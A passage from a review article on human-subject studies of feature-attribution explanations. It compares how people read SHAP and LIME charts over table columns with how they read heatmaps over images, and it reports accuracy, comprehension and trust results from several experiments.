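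The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw one of four versions of the heatmap. In the most accurate version, the highlighted region fully overlapped the bump. For the others, the researchers slid the region sideways until the overlap was 85, 70 or 55%, and kept the colours and smoothness the same. Participants predicted the class of 20 lines with feedback after each one, then of 20 more without feedback, and only the second 20 counted. Guessing would get half right, and even someone who knew the rule might miss a few, because the random walk could hide the bump.

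| Overlap with the true region | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

The step from 100 to 85% was inconclusive. Average accuracy was .066 lower, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017. Baer and colleagues had set .10, or two more mistakes in 20, as the smallest loss that would matter. The interval includes both larger losses and no loss, so a larger study would be needed to tell whether a slightly misplaced heatmap meaningfully reduces accuracy.

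Accuracy fell by another .081 at the next step down, to 70%, a statistically significant drop. Between 70% and 55% it fell by only .019, and the data were inconsistent with a loss as large as .10. Baer and colleagues see a threshold in this pattern. Part of the plateau may be a floor effect, however, since people at 70% were already close to chance and had little accuracy left to lose. The study also had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the worst maps misled people or just failed to help them.

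The average scores don't show how widely results varied among people with fully correct heatmaps. Of these 51 people, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, which would happen by guessing about six times in a thousand, while many of the others got about 10 right. With 70 or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse heatmaps seem to have mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the lines, rather than slightly lowering everyone's score.

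Participants also wrote down what pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders marked each answer as correct if it mentioned local peaks or valleys, and they agreed on 173 of the 200 before discussing the rest. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps named the rule, 31 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 6 found no pattern or described only the colours. Even among the 23 best predictors in this group, only 12 named the rule, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 gave none.

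Some of these people may have known what to look for but been unable to put it into words, and a two-word answer is hard to mark. Still, the result is directly relevant to Cinà and colleagues' argument about pixels. Like a pixel, a single point on a jagged line has no meaning of its own, and the heatmap shows only where to look. Nearly three quarters of the readers did not give the right pattern, even though the heatmap was faithful and the rule was simple. Real photographs may be easier in one respect, because readers already have names for features such as a dog's head, but a familiar name can also be the wrong description of what the model used.

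People's ratings of their own understanding barely reflected their accuracy. Among those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap 40% agreed, and at 55% overlap 37% did, although both groups performed barely better than chance. Ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps, and only weakly to moderately (between .28 and .43). Users' own sense of understanding would therefore give them little warning that a heatmap was misleading.

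### What people already know

Participants in that study had only the heatmap to go on, whereas people who are shown a photograph can also recognize what is in it. If a network labels 90% of photographs correctly, a person who always predicts the correct label will score 90% on forward simulation without looking at the heatmaps.

Chen and colleagues call a task *emulation* if people already know the right answers, as in recognising objects, and *discovery* if they do not, as in predicting who will commit another crime. Most everyday image tests are emulation and many tabular tests are discovery, so high scores on image tests are weaker evidence that participants understood the attributions. Prior knowledge can also raise scores on tabular tests. A participant who sees that someone has a master's degree may guess "high income", and will often match the model without using the attributions.

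Their formal analysis covers what an explanation can add for a person who has no such intuitions. Let *y* be the right answer for an input, *ŷ* the model's prediction, and *E* an explanation computed from the model alone. The result depends on whether the person can see *ŷ*:

- If the prediction is hidden, *E* can improve the person's guess at *ŷ*, because both come from the same model.
- If the prediction is visible, *E* cannot improve the person's judgement of *y*, or of whether *ŷ* is wrong, beyond what the prediction already allows. Once the input and the model are fixed, *E* carries no further information about *y*.

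They illustrate this with an alien who sorts articles by topic but knows no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that this string of symbols goes with the model's "sports" label, but not whether the label is right. A person who knows what basketball is can learn both.

The proof assumes that the prediction is the best guess the model contains, and it covers one case at a time. It does not cover displays that also report how often the model was right when it relied on a given word, which is information Chen and colleagues recommend adding. Within those limits, the analysis implies that when an explanation improves people's decisions, the improvement depends partly on what they already knew. The same attribution could therefore help experienced nurses but not students, even if both groups read the scores equally well.

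In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, 242 US adults used two columns, age and education, to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers made up both the prediction shown with each profile and the highlight on the column that supposedly mattered most. The 106 participants who saw the columns labeled only "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the prediction 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names, so the names changed how people used the same kind of display.

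Among 70 of the participants, agreement with a prediction depended much more on their prior beliefs than on which feature the explanation highlighted. All 70 believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. They agreed with 91% of the predictions that fitted those beliefs when education was highlighted, and with 84% when age was highlighted. When a prediction contradicted their expectations, they agreed at most 25% of the time. The experiment measured agreement and used no real model, so it cannot show whether anyone read the highlight correctly.

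Researchers can keep prior knowledge out of a test, but every method has a drawback. Hiding the column names stops people from using them to guess, but it removes the predefined meaning that is supposed to make table attributions readable. Using an invented rule lets researchers mark answers exactly, but it makes the task unlike anything a doctor does. Researchers can also choose cases so that the model is wrong on half of them. Anyone who guesses the true label then scores only 50%, but participants see a model that errs far more often than it would in use.

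### Comparing images with tables

Hase and Bansal used the last of these approaches in the closest thing to a controlled comparison of data types. They used the same two tests and the same explanation methods for a table and for text. The table was a public dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The texts were single sentences from film reviews, which a model classified as positive or negative. About 30 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics took part, several of them twice, and gave 2,166 answers.

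In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the other test, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of its output for the original input. Half of the edits changed the model's output.

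Without explanations, people were right 70.7% of the time on the tabular data and 62.7% on the text. LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on the tabular data (margin of error 8.8) and by 0.99 points on the text (margin of error 9.6). Three other methods and a combination of all four produced no clear gain on either kind of data when the two tests were pooled.

The study shows that LIME helped with the table, but not that it helped more with the table than with the text. The two gains differ by about 10 points, and a rough calculation from the published margins puts the uncertainty of that difference at about 13 points. The result is therefore only weak support for the view that scores over named columns are easier to use.

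One of their examples also shows that a correct reading can lead to a wrong prediction. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME had given the five words it selected weights below .04, against a starting value of .91, so anyone who read the weights correctly would have expected no switch. After people saw explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

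In Hase and Bansal's study, participants rated explanations higher for tabular data than for text, with LIME averaging 5.36 out of 7 for tabular data and 4.78 for text. But the study found no evidence that higher ratings went with correct answers. Comparing data types by ratings alone could therefore favour tabular data for reasons unrelated to how accurately users interpret the explanations.

Studies of text can't substitute for studies of images either, because most words, unlike pixels, have a predefined meaning. Truss and colleagues used the same measure for images, tables and text in one study, but it was perceived understanding, and only one of the seven displays was an image, a heatmap over a circuit board. The heatmap's average rating was 3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for a LIME chart of heart-attack risk and 3.90 for a SHAP display of one patient's risk of death. The displays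 also differed in subject, method and layout, so the small gaps in ratings can't be attributed to data type. No published study appears to test both images and tables with one objective measure.

Comparing scores across separate studies doesn't fill the gap, because equal scores can mean different things. An accuracy of 69% is 38% of the way from guessing to a perfect score with two options, and 54% with three. The tasks also differ. *CoAX* (2026), which studied forward simulation on tables with five columns, notes that image explanations also require users to turn a highlighted area into a concept. An image test measures that step together with everything after it.

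A fairer comparison would plant the same kind of known rule in images and in tabular data, so that the correct answer is equally certain for both. It would ask people the same question with and without the attribution, and compare the gains instead of the raw scores. It would also need to ask people to name the rule, since many of the participants who predicted best in the study by Baer and colleagues could not name it.

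## How people read attributions over table columns

People reading a chart that puts a column name beside every bar can make two kinds of mistake. They can misunderstand the column, for example by not knowing that GTP is a liver enzyme, or they can misunderstand the score, for example by thinking a long positive bar means that raising the column's value would raise the output. Cinà and colleagues claimed only that a predefined meaning prevents mistakes about the column. Most experiments with tables use everyday columns or describe them to participants first, so they mainly reveal mistakes about scores.

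### Nine questions about a house price

Collaris and colleagues tested how well people read SHAP charts. They trained a model on Boston house prices from the 1970s, using 12 columns such as crime rate, number of rooms and tax rate, and described each one to participants. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree. They saw the prediction for one house as a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot, and answered nine questions about it. They then answered the same kinds of question about a second house, with a different chart.

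Two questions were about size, such as which column contributed most. Four were about direction, such as which columns raised or lowered the price. Three were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two columns.

The first experiment had 267 participants. The paper plots accuracy for each question but gives exact figures for only two. Converting the coefficients of its statistical model into percentages gives these estimates for a typical participant:

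| Chart | Size | Direction | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Most participants could find the longest bars, but they got only about half of the other questions right. Two hard questions lowered those averages. One asked for the smallest set of columns that would put the price above a given amount. If any set that put the price above that amount had been accepted, 52% of participants would have answered correctly.

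For the other hard question, participants had to say what happens to the predicted price if a column's value increases. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% said that the price would rise or fall. Without this question, accuracy on direction with a bar chart would be roughly 55 to 60%.

Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common-sense assumptions, such as that more crime must lower house prices. If so, knowing what the column meant helped cause the mistake, because someone looking at a bar labelled "F4" would not have made that kind of assumption.

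Some of the quiz's questions also can't be answered reliably from SHAP scores. One asked which columns would raise the predicted price if the model did not consider them. The expected answer was presumably the columns with negative scores, but a Shapley score does not measure the effect of removing a column. Two of the additivity questions asked which columns would put the price above a given amount if the model considered them. Adding up their scores can also give the wrong answer, because each score includes a share of the column's interactions with the others. A participant with full marks would therefore have read the chart as intended but might still have false beliefs about the model.

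The choice of chart made less difference than the type of question. Force plots did worse than bar charts when people saw them first, but the gap disappeared among people who had already used another chart. Waterfall plots, which are designed to show how scores add up, had no significant advantage over bar charts on the first house. They did slightly better on direction and additivity on the second house, so the results don't prove that the two charts are equally good.

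Collaris and colleagues then tried to fix some odd features of the standard designs by running the waterfall plot from top to bottom and moving the force plot's positive scores to the right. Another 279 people took the same quiz, bringing the total to 546, but the new designs brought no notable improvement. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller, though the evidence was weak. Bar charts are a sensible default because they are simpler, but none of the three charts solved the main problem of what people inferred from the bars.

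### Predicting a model from five columns

*CoAX* studied how people reason with such charts by asking 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's output for cases described by five columns. For wine, the columns were vinegar taint, sulphur dioxide, pH, sulphates and alcohol, and the model sorted each wine into one of two types. Participants learned from feedback after each case.

The students worked with two of three displays. One showed only the column values. Another added signed bars pointing towards one label or the other. The third had unsigned bars, which showed only the scores that supported the model's prediction and not which label it had predicted.

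With no bars, people looked for a few columns that seemed to matter in general and ignored the rest. With unsigned bars, they used three different strategies:

- Some looked at the columns with the longest bars in the current case, then tried to remember earlier cases with similar values in those columns.
- Some worked out from experience which label each value favoured, such as high sulphates for one type, and then added up the bars on each side.
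- Some looked for patterns in the bars alone. One student decided that a wine was type 1 whenever vinegar taint had a longer bar than alcohol.

The last strategy is flawed because it ignores the column values. Vinegar taint could have a long bar because the wine has a lot of it or very little, and the two may favour different labels. The student mistook the scores for measurements of the wine, and knowing what vinegar taint is does nothing to prevent that mistake.

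A few students stopped using the attribution bars and went back to looking for columns that mattered in general. One explained that predictions based on the bars were "sometimes" wrong anyway.

With signed bars, everyone compared the total length of the bars on each side and chose the side with the greater total. Many looked only at the longest bars unless the case was close, and one person counted colours.

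### The larger study

The researchers then recruited people online for a larger experiment. About a third failed the screening questions on how to read the display, which left 335 participants. Each participant worked with one display and one of three datasets, on wine, income or forest cover. After ten training cases with feedback, they predicted the model's output for 18 cases with the bars and 18 without, then repeated all of this in a second session. Guessing would be right about half the time.

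| Display | Income | Forest cover | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw bars | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Unsigned bars, hidden at test | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Unsigned bars, shown at test | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed bars, hidden at test | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Signed bars, shown at test | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |

While they could see signed bars, people were more accurate than those who never saw bars, by 17 points for income, 23 for wine and 37 for forest cover. Unsigned bars gave a clear advantage only for income.

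To work out which strategy each person used, the researchers wrote a small program for each one and checked which program best matched the person's answers. The programs predict a new case from remembered ones, giving more weight to cases that are similar or recent. For the strategy of adding up bars, the probability of choosing one of the labels is

$$P = \sigma\Bigl(\zeta \sum_{r} s_r\, y_r\Bigr)$$

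where *s_r* is the length of column *r*'s bar, *y_r* is +1 if the column favours that label and −1 if it favours the other, *ζ* is how strongly the person responds to the total, and *σ* converts the result into a probability. With unsigned bars, the person has to remember from earlier cases which label a value favours. With signed bars, the direction is on the screen.

In this analysis, only 3 to 7% of sessions with unsigned bars fitted the strategy of reading patterns in the bars alone, while 22 to 35% fitted the strategy of ignoring the bars. Ignoring the attribution was therefore a more common problem than misreading it in this way. About 14% of participants' answers looked most like guesses.

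How well the programs describe people depends on the measure. With signed bars, the programs assigned a typical probability of 73% to the answers people chose, compared with 65% for the best of three ordinary machine-learning models. They were also ahead with unsigned bars (68% to 55%) and with no bars (63% to 56%). But the programs have several adjustable settings, and they did less well on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra settings. On this criterion, where lower is better, they scored 25.7 with signed bars, worse than a small neural network (21.3) and a nearest-neighbour model (22.3). They were only slightly ahead with the other two displays.

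The programs' average accuracy also tracked people's across conditions, with a correlation of .988. But the researchers had tuned the programs to the same people's answers, so the students' own descriptions are better evidence that people add up signed bars.

### Adding up the chart or understanding the model

Someone who makes a prediction by adding up signed bars doesn't need to know anything about wine. The sum depends only on the length and direction of each bar on the screen, so the person would make the same prediction with the names and values of all five columns covered.

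The method works because SHAP scores and the base value add up to the model's output, so the total largely reveals the answer. LIME's scores add up to an approximation of that output. This difference may be why accuracy was highest for forest cover, the only one of the three datasets with SHAP explanations, although the data and models also differed.

Hiding the bars at test time better tests what people learned about the model. For forest cover, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 56.6%, about the same as for people who had never seen the bars. These participants had learned to use the chart but apparently learned little about the model. For wine and income, people trained on signed bars still scored 5 and 11 points higher, respectively, than those who had never seen any bars.

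*CoAX* describes a general trend in which people trained with bars did significantly better, when tested without the bars, than people who had never had them. Its tables show a significant difference in only one of six comparisons, unsigned bars on the wine data. The 11-point gap for income is large enough to be interesting but did not pass the paper's significance test.

Familiar columns may have helped with the income data, which used age, years of education, marital status, sex and capital gains, whereas the forest data used elevation, hillshade and distances to roads and water. It is easier to remember that the model favours married people than that it favours a certain hillshade. But the three datasets also differed in how hard the model was to predict, so this is a guess.

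Adding up the bars is a correct way to read an additive attribution, and it helps users see which columns outweighed the others in one case. But doing this correctly isn't evidence that a person could predict the model's output in a new case without a chart. When study participants can see signed bars, high accuracy mostly shows that they can compare the bars' lengths.

This success came on a different task from the house-price quiz, where people got only about half of the additivity questions right. In *CoAX*, participants had to decide which side was longer and had ten rounds of feedback, whereas in the quiz they had to work out dollar amounts without feedback.

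### Hiding the column names

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP on a model that sorted Boston house prices into low, medium and high. In a trial run, people interpreted the chart using their own ideas about columns such as crime rate instead of the scores. The researchers therefore renamed the five columns F1 to F5.

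Their 46 participants all had experience in machine learning or data science, though most had never used an explanation method like these. With no column names to go by, any mistake had to be about the scores. There were plenty:

- SHAP's software stretched the bars to fill the plot, so a column could have a long bar even when every contribution was tiny. Eight participants complained that the changing scales had fooled them.
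- LIME describes a column by a range, such as F1 below 0.26. Two houses with the same predicted price could have different ranges for the same column, and participants took this for an inconsistency.
- LIME showed that a value made the predicted class less likely, but with three classes it did not show which of the other two became more likely.

A reader comparing two charts naturally assumes that bars of equal length mean equal contributions. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales, which would make that assumption correct.

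They also asked participants to predict the model's output for two houses that it had misclassified. Participants who saw LIME explanations got 20 of 48 answers right, and those who saw SHAP explanations got 15 of 44. Guessing among the three classes would get a third right. The researchers then added explanations of other misclassified houses and of houses near the boundary between classes. Correct answers rose to 31 of 48 with LIME and 23 of 44 with SHAP.

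More examples probably helped, since people need cases on both sides to see where the model changes its answer. But the second round used the same houses and questions as the first and had no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the gain.

People misjudged their own understanding. Of 20 participants asked which of two earlier tasks had been harder, 15 chose the first, and one of them said it had been clear how to use the charts in the second. Yet none of the 15 had answered the second task's questions correctly.

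The trial run and the quiz by Collaris and colleagues suggest that knowing what a column means can make it harder to read its score correctly. When a column's name suggests an answer, people may not check whether the score supports it.

### Choosing models and judging cases

People usually look at an attribution to help them make a decision. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 online workers to compare pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Both were tested on New York listings, and the New York model was more accurate. Participants saw a bar chart for each model and chose the model they thought would do better in practice.

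The bars came from SHAP, from the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso regression), or, as a placebo, from a random-number generator. Some participants saw models with 19 numerical columns, and others saw models with eight more columns, six of them yes-or-no columns for categories.

| Source of the bars | 19 columns | 27 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
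| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People who saw random bars, which contain no information about either model, still chose correctly 60.2% of the time with 27 columns. Dinu and colleagues think these people may have picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown. This strategy would have been right for six of the ten examples with 27 columns and five of the ten with 19, close to the observed scores.

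Compared with this placebo, SHAP raised accuracy by about 9 points with 27 columns and 3 points with 19. Only ridge and lasso weights with 27 columns made decisions worse, with ridge weights lowering accuracy by 13.5 points.

The ridge and lasso bars showed the models' actual weights, so they represented the models exactly. People still did worse with them than with random numbers, which suggests that a faithful explanation isn't enough. One possible reason is that a weight depends on the units of its column and on which other columns are present, so a large weight needn't mean a large contribution.

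Participants also had to know which columns should matter for prices in New York, so someone could read both charts perfectly and still choose the wrong model.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task, fraud review, to test whether it matters to users which version of the Shapley value they get. It compared eight versions, which differ in their baselines, such as zero, the column's average, random values from the data or values from similar cases. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews in all. The screen looked the same each time, with a risk score, a bar chart and short written reasons, and participants did not know which version they had.

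No version of the explanation significantly changed how often people made the right decision. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds in reviews without an explanation. These estimates are imprecise, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible.

How the method filled in missing columns affected how people felt about the charts. The odds of calling an explanation clear were 1.52 times the average when the method drew a separate random value for each missing column, but 0.57 times the average when it used zero. Confidence rose most when the method drew values from similar cases, with odds 1.58 times those for no explanation.

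Drawing values from similar cases can also give credit to a column the model never reads, as in the earlier example of two creatinine columns. The bar for such a column could make an analyst more confident in a decision that the column didn't influence. Participants in the study weren't asked what they thought the scores meant, so the results can't show whether this happened. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that extra confidence without extra accuracy could lead people to rely too much on the model.

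They also found that none of the computed measures of explanation quality they tested was positively associated with how clear people found the explanations or how confident they were. Explanations that concentrated the score on a few columns were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

### Better comprehension and lower trust

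A person who understands a model may have good reason to distrust it. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed people explanations of a model that used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend whether to approve a loan. The model was plainly biased, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set.

In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six displays. They answered questions about what the model would decide, which column mattered most and which columns pushed towards each decision. Average comprehension scores were highest for LIME (41.2), then SHAP's waterfall plot (39.7), SHAP's force plot (38.7) and the ELI5 tool's table of contributions (36.3). Scores were much lower for the two other displays, which did not state the contributions and instead gave if-then rules (23.0) or a curve of how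 the output would change with each column (23.9).

The curves scored low partly because the questions required each column's contribution, which people had to estimate from a curve but could read directly in the other displays. The curves might have scored highest on different questions, because they show what happens when a value changes. In the house-price quiz, 91% of participants wrongly tried to read that from a SHAP chart.

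People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −.28), apparently because they noticed the bias. Once Kaufman and colleagues accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant direct effect on trust.

Three further experiments, with another 380 people, tested this more directly. Adding printed contributions to the curves raised comprehension and perceived bias, and lowered trust. Replacing the biased model with a fairer one raised trust, as it should. But a more complicated display of the same model also raised trust a little, because people noticed less bias.

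How much people trust a model is a bad measure of how well they read its attribution charts. A company that chose charts by how much customers trusted the model could end up with the ones that make the model's faults hardest to see.

Some people also reacted to the column names regardless of the scores. Kaufman and colleagues report that some participants called the model discriminatory because sex and age were among the columns, even when they saw the fair version. These participants understood what the columns recorded, but they mistakenly took a column's presence as proof that it had influenced the decision.

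How well people thought they understood the model was only a weak guide to how well they did, with a correlation of .33.

### Experienced readers

Experience did not consistently help people avoid these mistakes. In the combined data from the two house-price experiments, people who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower on the quiz. In the study by Jalali and colleagues, more experienced participants did better with SHAP but worse with LIME. They were often quick and confident with LIME, and the people who took longer got more right.

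In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 to see whether two tools helped them find common problems in data and models. One tool was SHAP, and the other builds models with a curve for each column that people can inspect directly. Many of the data scientists misunderstood what the tools were for. Some relied on them too much, and others used them too little.

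The data scientists needed to know what they could learn about the model from the chart, and being familiar with the data doesn't teach them that. A better column name would not have solved this problem, because data scientists can already look up what a column records.

People may misread attributions partly because they stop examining an explanation once it seems good enough. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) explain their findings on interpretability tools by this habit, which psychologists call satisficing. They also made the tools interactive to encourage people to think harder, but this did not help. An attribution with familiar column names may be especially easy to accept because it seems to need no interpretation.

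Experts may differ from novices more in caution than in accuracy. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* and found that novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts were guided by efficiency and caution. The study did not score how accurately participants read the tools' output, so it doesn't show whether the cautious experts drew fewer false conclusions.

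## How people read heatmaps over pixels

A heatmap has no column names, so its readers must work out what the colours refer to. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested a very simple version of this task. They wrote captions on photographs and asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether a network relied more on the picture or the caption. The answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

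### The picture or the caption

The researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption. In one training set, every cab had "cab" written under it, and in another, all the captions were random.

Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. A network that relied on the caption should do badly. By this test, all four networks relied more on the picture when they classified cabs. For cucumbers, their reliance varied, and networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate without them.

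This only approximates the ground truth about which cue the network uses. A network that does well without captions may still use a caption when one is present, and if the captions are always correct, either the image or the caption would be enough to recognise a cab. There is much less doubt with random captions, because they carried no information about the class.

Participants recruited online saw heatmaps for either the network with perfect captions or the one with random captions. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of a picture. For each class and method, participants looked at four photographs with their heatmaps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales and their confidence on a five-point scale.

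For cabs, people thought the network with perfect captions relied more on the caption than on the image, and they saw no clear difference for the network with random captions. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one heatmap method led people to the right answer, the other did not.

The experiment tested the heatmaps and their readers together, so it doesn't show whether the heatmaps were wrong or people misread them. The heatmaps may have been unfaithful, since Zhou and colleagues later found that none of five methods consistently highlighted a planted cue. But the heatmaps are also hard to judge by eye, because a caption is much smaller than the picture. A reader has to decide whether a few bright letters outweigh fainter colour spread over a whole cab.

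The paper's own method, TCAV, measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. Its scores closely followed the answer key, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people could read those scores correctly. The experiment is therefore evidence against two kinds of heatmap, but it doesn't show that people understand TCAV better than heatmaps.

### Place, object and property

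The caption experiment tested only whether people could tell which part of the image the network was using, but most people who use a heatmap want to know more. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a network correctly detects a train and the heatmap highlights the rails underneath it. A viewer can see that the rails are highlighted, but to know what the network has learned, they must also work out which property of the rails it responds to.

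In another of their photographs, the same network detected a train where there was none. The heatmap highlighted edges near the bottom that only looked like rails. The network may respond to a certain arrangement of edges, whether or not they belong to a railway. Someone who had seen only the first photograph and concluded "it uses the rails" would have identified the right place and object, but would wrongly predict how the network behaves on other pictures.

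People can usually identify what a heatmap highlights, even when they see very little of the picture. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) blacked out all but the most important 5% of each image. In their first experiment, 24 people saw a word such as "desert" for one second, then saw a fragment and pressed a key to say whether it matched the word. Some fragments came from Grad-CAM and others from XRAI, which divides a picture into regions and scores each one using Integrated Gradients. The comparison fragments showed areas that other people had looked at or outlined as important.

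Participants made errors on 9.5% of the Grad-CAM fragments and 13.2% of the XRAI fragments, compared with 6.0% for gaze and 7.1% for outlines. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, but the task was fairly easy, since a mismatched word could be as different as "lighthouse" for a fragment of desert. The difference between Grad-CAM and XRAI also depended on the picture. For offices and dining rooms, people responded in 938 milliseconds to a Grad-CAM fragment and 1,210 to an XRAI fragment, but for lighthouses and windmills the two methods were about equally fast.

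Müller and colleagues showed the same image fragments to people and to the network that the heatmaps explained. People and the network largely agreed on which of the fragments chosen by heatmaps were easy to classify, but they diverged on the fragments chosen by humans. The network therefore cannot always use a region that people recognise easily.

Naming gets harder when a picture contains several objects. Some newer vision-language models, such as CLIP, can also compare a picture with any text, so a user can request a heatmap for "sheep" even if the picture shows only a horse and a dog. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) explains that the map often colours the horse or the dog.

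The reason is that these models represent words as vectors, and vectors for related words point in similar directions. If the heatmap depends linearly on the word's vector, the map for "sheep" is

$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

where θ is the angle between the vectors for "sheep" and "dog", and *V*<sub>rest</sub> comes from the part of "sheep" that it does not share with "dog". The cosine averaged 0.59 over all pairs of the 1,000 class names in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and it was never zero. A map for an absent animal can therefore inherit much of the map for an animal that is present. Someone who looks at such a map and says "dog" has correctly named the coloured object, but the map was supposed to be about sheep.

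Bilgiç and colleagues remove the shared part of the vector before computing the heatmap. They showed 200 people heatmaps made with and without this correction, for photographs with at least two different objects, and asked which class the model was focusing on. With the correction, people named the class correctly more often and were more confident and more trusting. Participants only had to name a class, so the study doesn't show whether they knew which property of the object the model used.

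In Baer and colleagues' experiment with jagged lines, most people could not say what the supposed AI was detecting, even when the heatmap marked exactly the right place.

### Predicting a classifier

A person who can't name the property might still learn enough to predict what the network will do. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people with a technical background. The participants had to predict whether a network that detected 20 kinds of object would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each new photograph, they studied 12 similar ones: six in which the network had correctly found the animal, three in which it had missed the animal, and three in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there.

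Half of the participants also saw a heatmap beside each of the 12 examples. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time and divides it among the inputs. The new photographs never had heatmaps, so people had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

People shown heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those not shown them. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing the network's numerical scores made no significant difference, and people shown heatmaps were no more confident than those who weren't.

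Even 60.7% is a low score on this test. The 14 photographs included six correct detections, four missed animals and four false alarms, but none in which the network correctly reported no animal. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have been right on 10 of the 14, or 71%. Participants could not have known this, but scoring below 71% shows how little they could anticipate the network's behaviour.

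They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of their predictions, but it was correct on only 42.9% of the photographs. Across all participants, predictions were right for 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the missed animals.

The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the network's errors, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for missed animals. These figures appear to come from the participants who saw heatmaps, because they fit that group's overall average. If so, heatmaps made almost no difference where the network was right, and most of their benefit came from photographs in which it missed the animal. That would be surprising, since Alqaraawi and colleagues note that heatmaps for missed animals usually highlight very little. They also caution that their study design doesn't support conclusions about each kind of outcome separately.

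Heatmaps had a much larger effect on how people described the network. Participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. Without heatmaps, the figure was 54.6%, and participants mentioned the background and colours more often.

It isn't clear that the descriptions became more accurate. A network can be sensitive to contrast or lighting, which are properties of the whole image rather than of any one region. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may lead people to overlook such properties.

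### Spotting a faulty model

Heatmaps might be more useful to people who only need to notice that a network is relying on the wrong part of an image. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, the 2020 study with the quality testers, included a dog-breed classifier that had learned to rely on the background. Other versions were trained on data with wrong labels, had their final layer reset to random weights, or were given pictures of breeds absent from their training data. Participants saw four breeds at a time, with the predicted labels and one of three kinds of heatmap.

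Participants rated the normal model's readiness for sale at a median of 4 out of 5 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. They gave the model that relied on the background median ratings of 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said that this model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but some of them still recommended it.

Participants were much firmer about the model with wrong training labels, which got medians of 1, 2 and 1. Their main reason was its predictions. They could see the wrong breed written beside a dog, so they didn't need a heatmap to know something was wrong. They also rejected the reset model and the one with unfamiliar breeds mainly because of the predicted labels.

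The researchers point out that people who know nothing about the subject may rely less on the labels, because they can't tell which ones are wrong. Every participant saw heatmaps, so the ratings do not show how many people would have rejected the background model without them. The study does show that people can correctly identify the area a heatmap highlights and still be unsure what to do about it. For example, a tester may not know whether a network that relies on the background will fail on a customer's pictures.

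### Deciding whether a label is right

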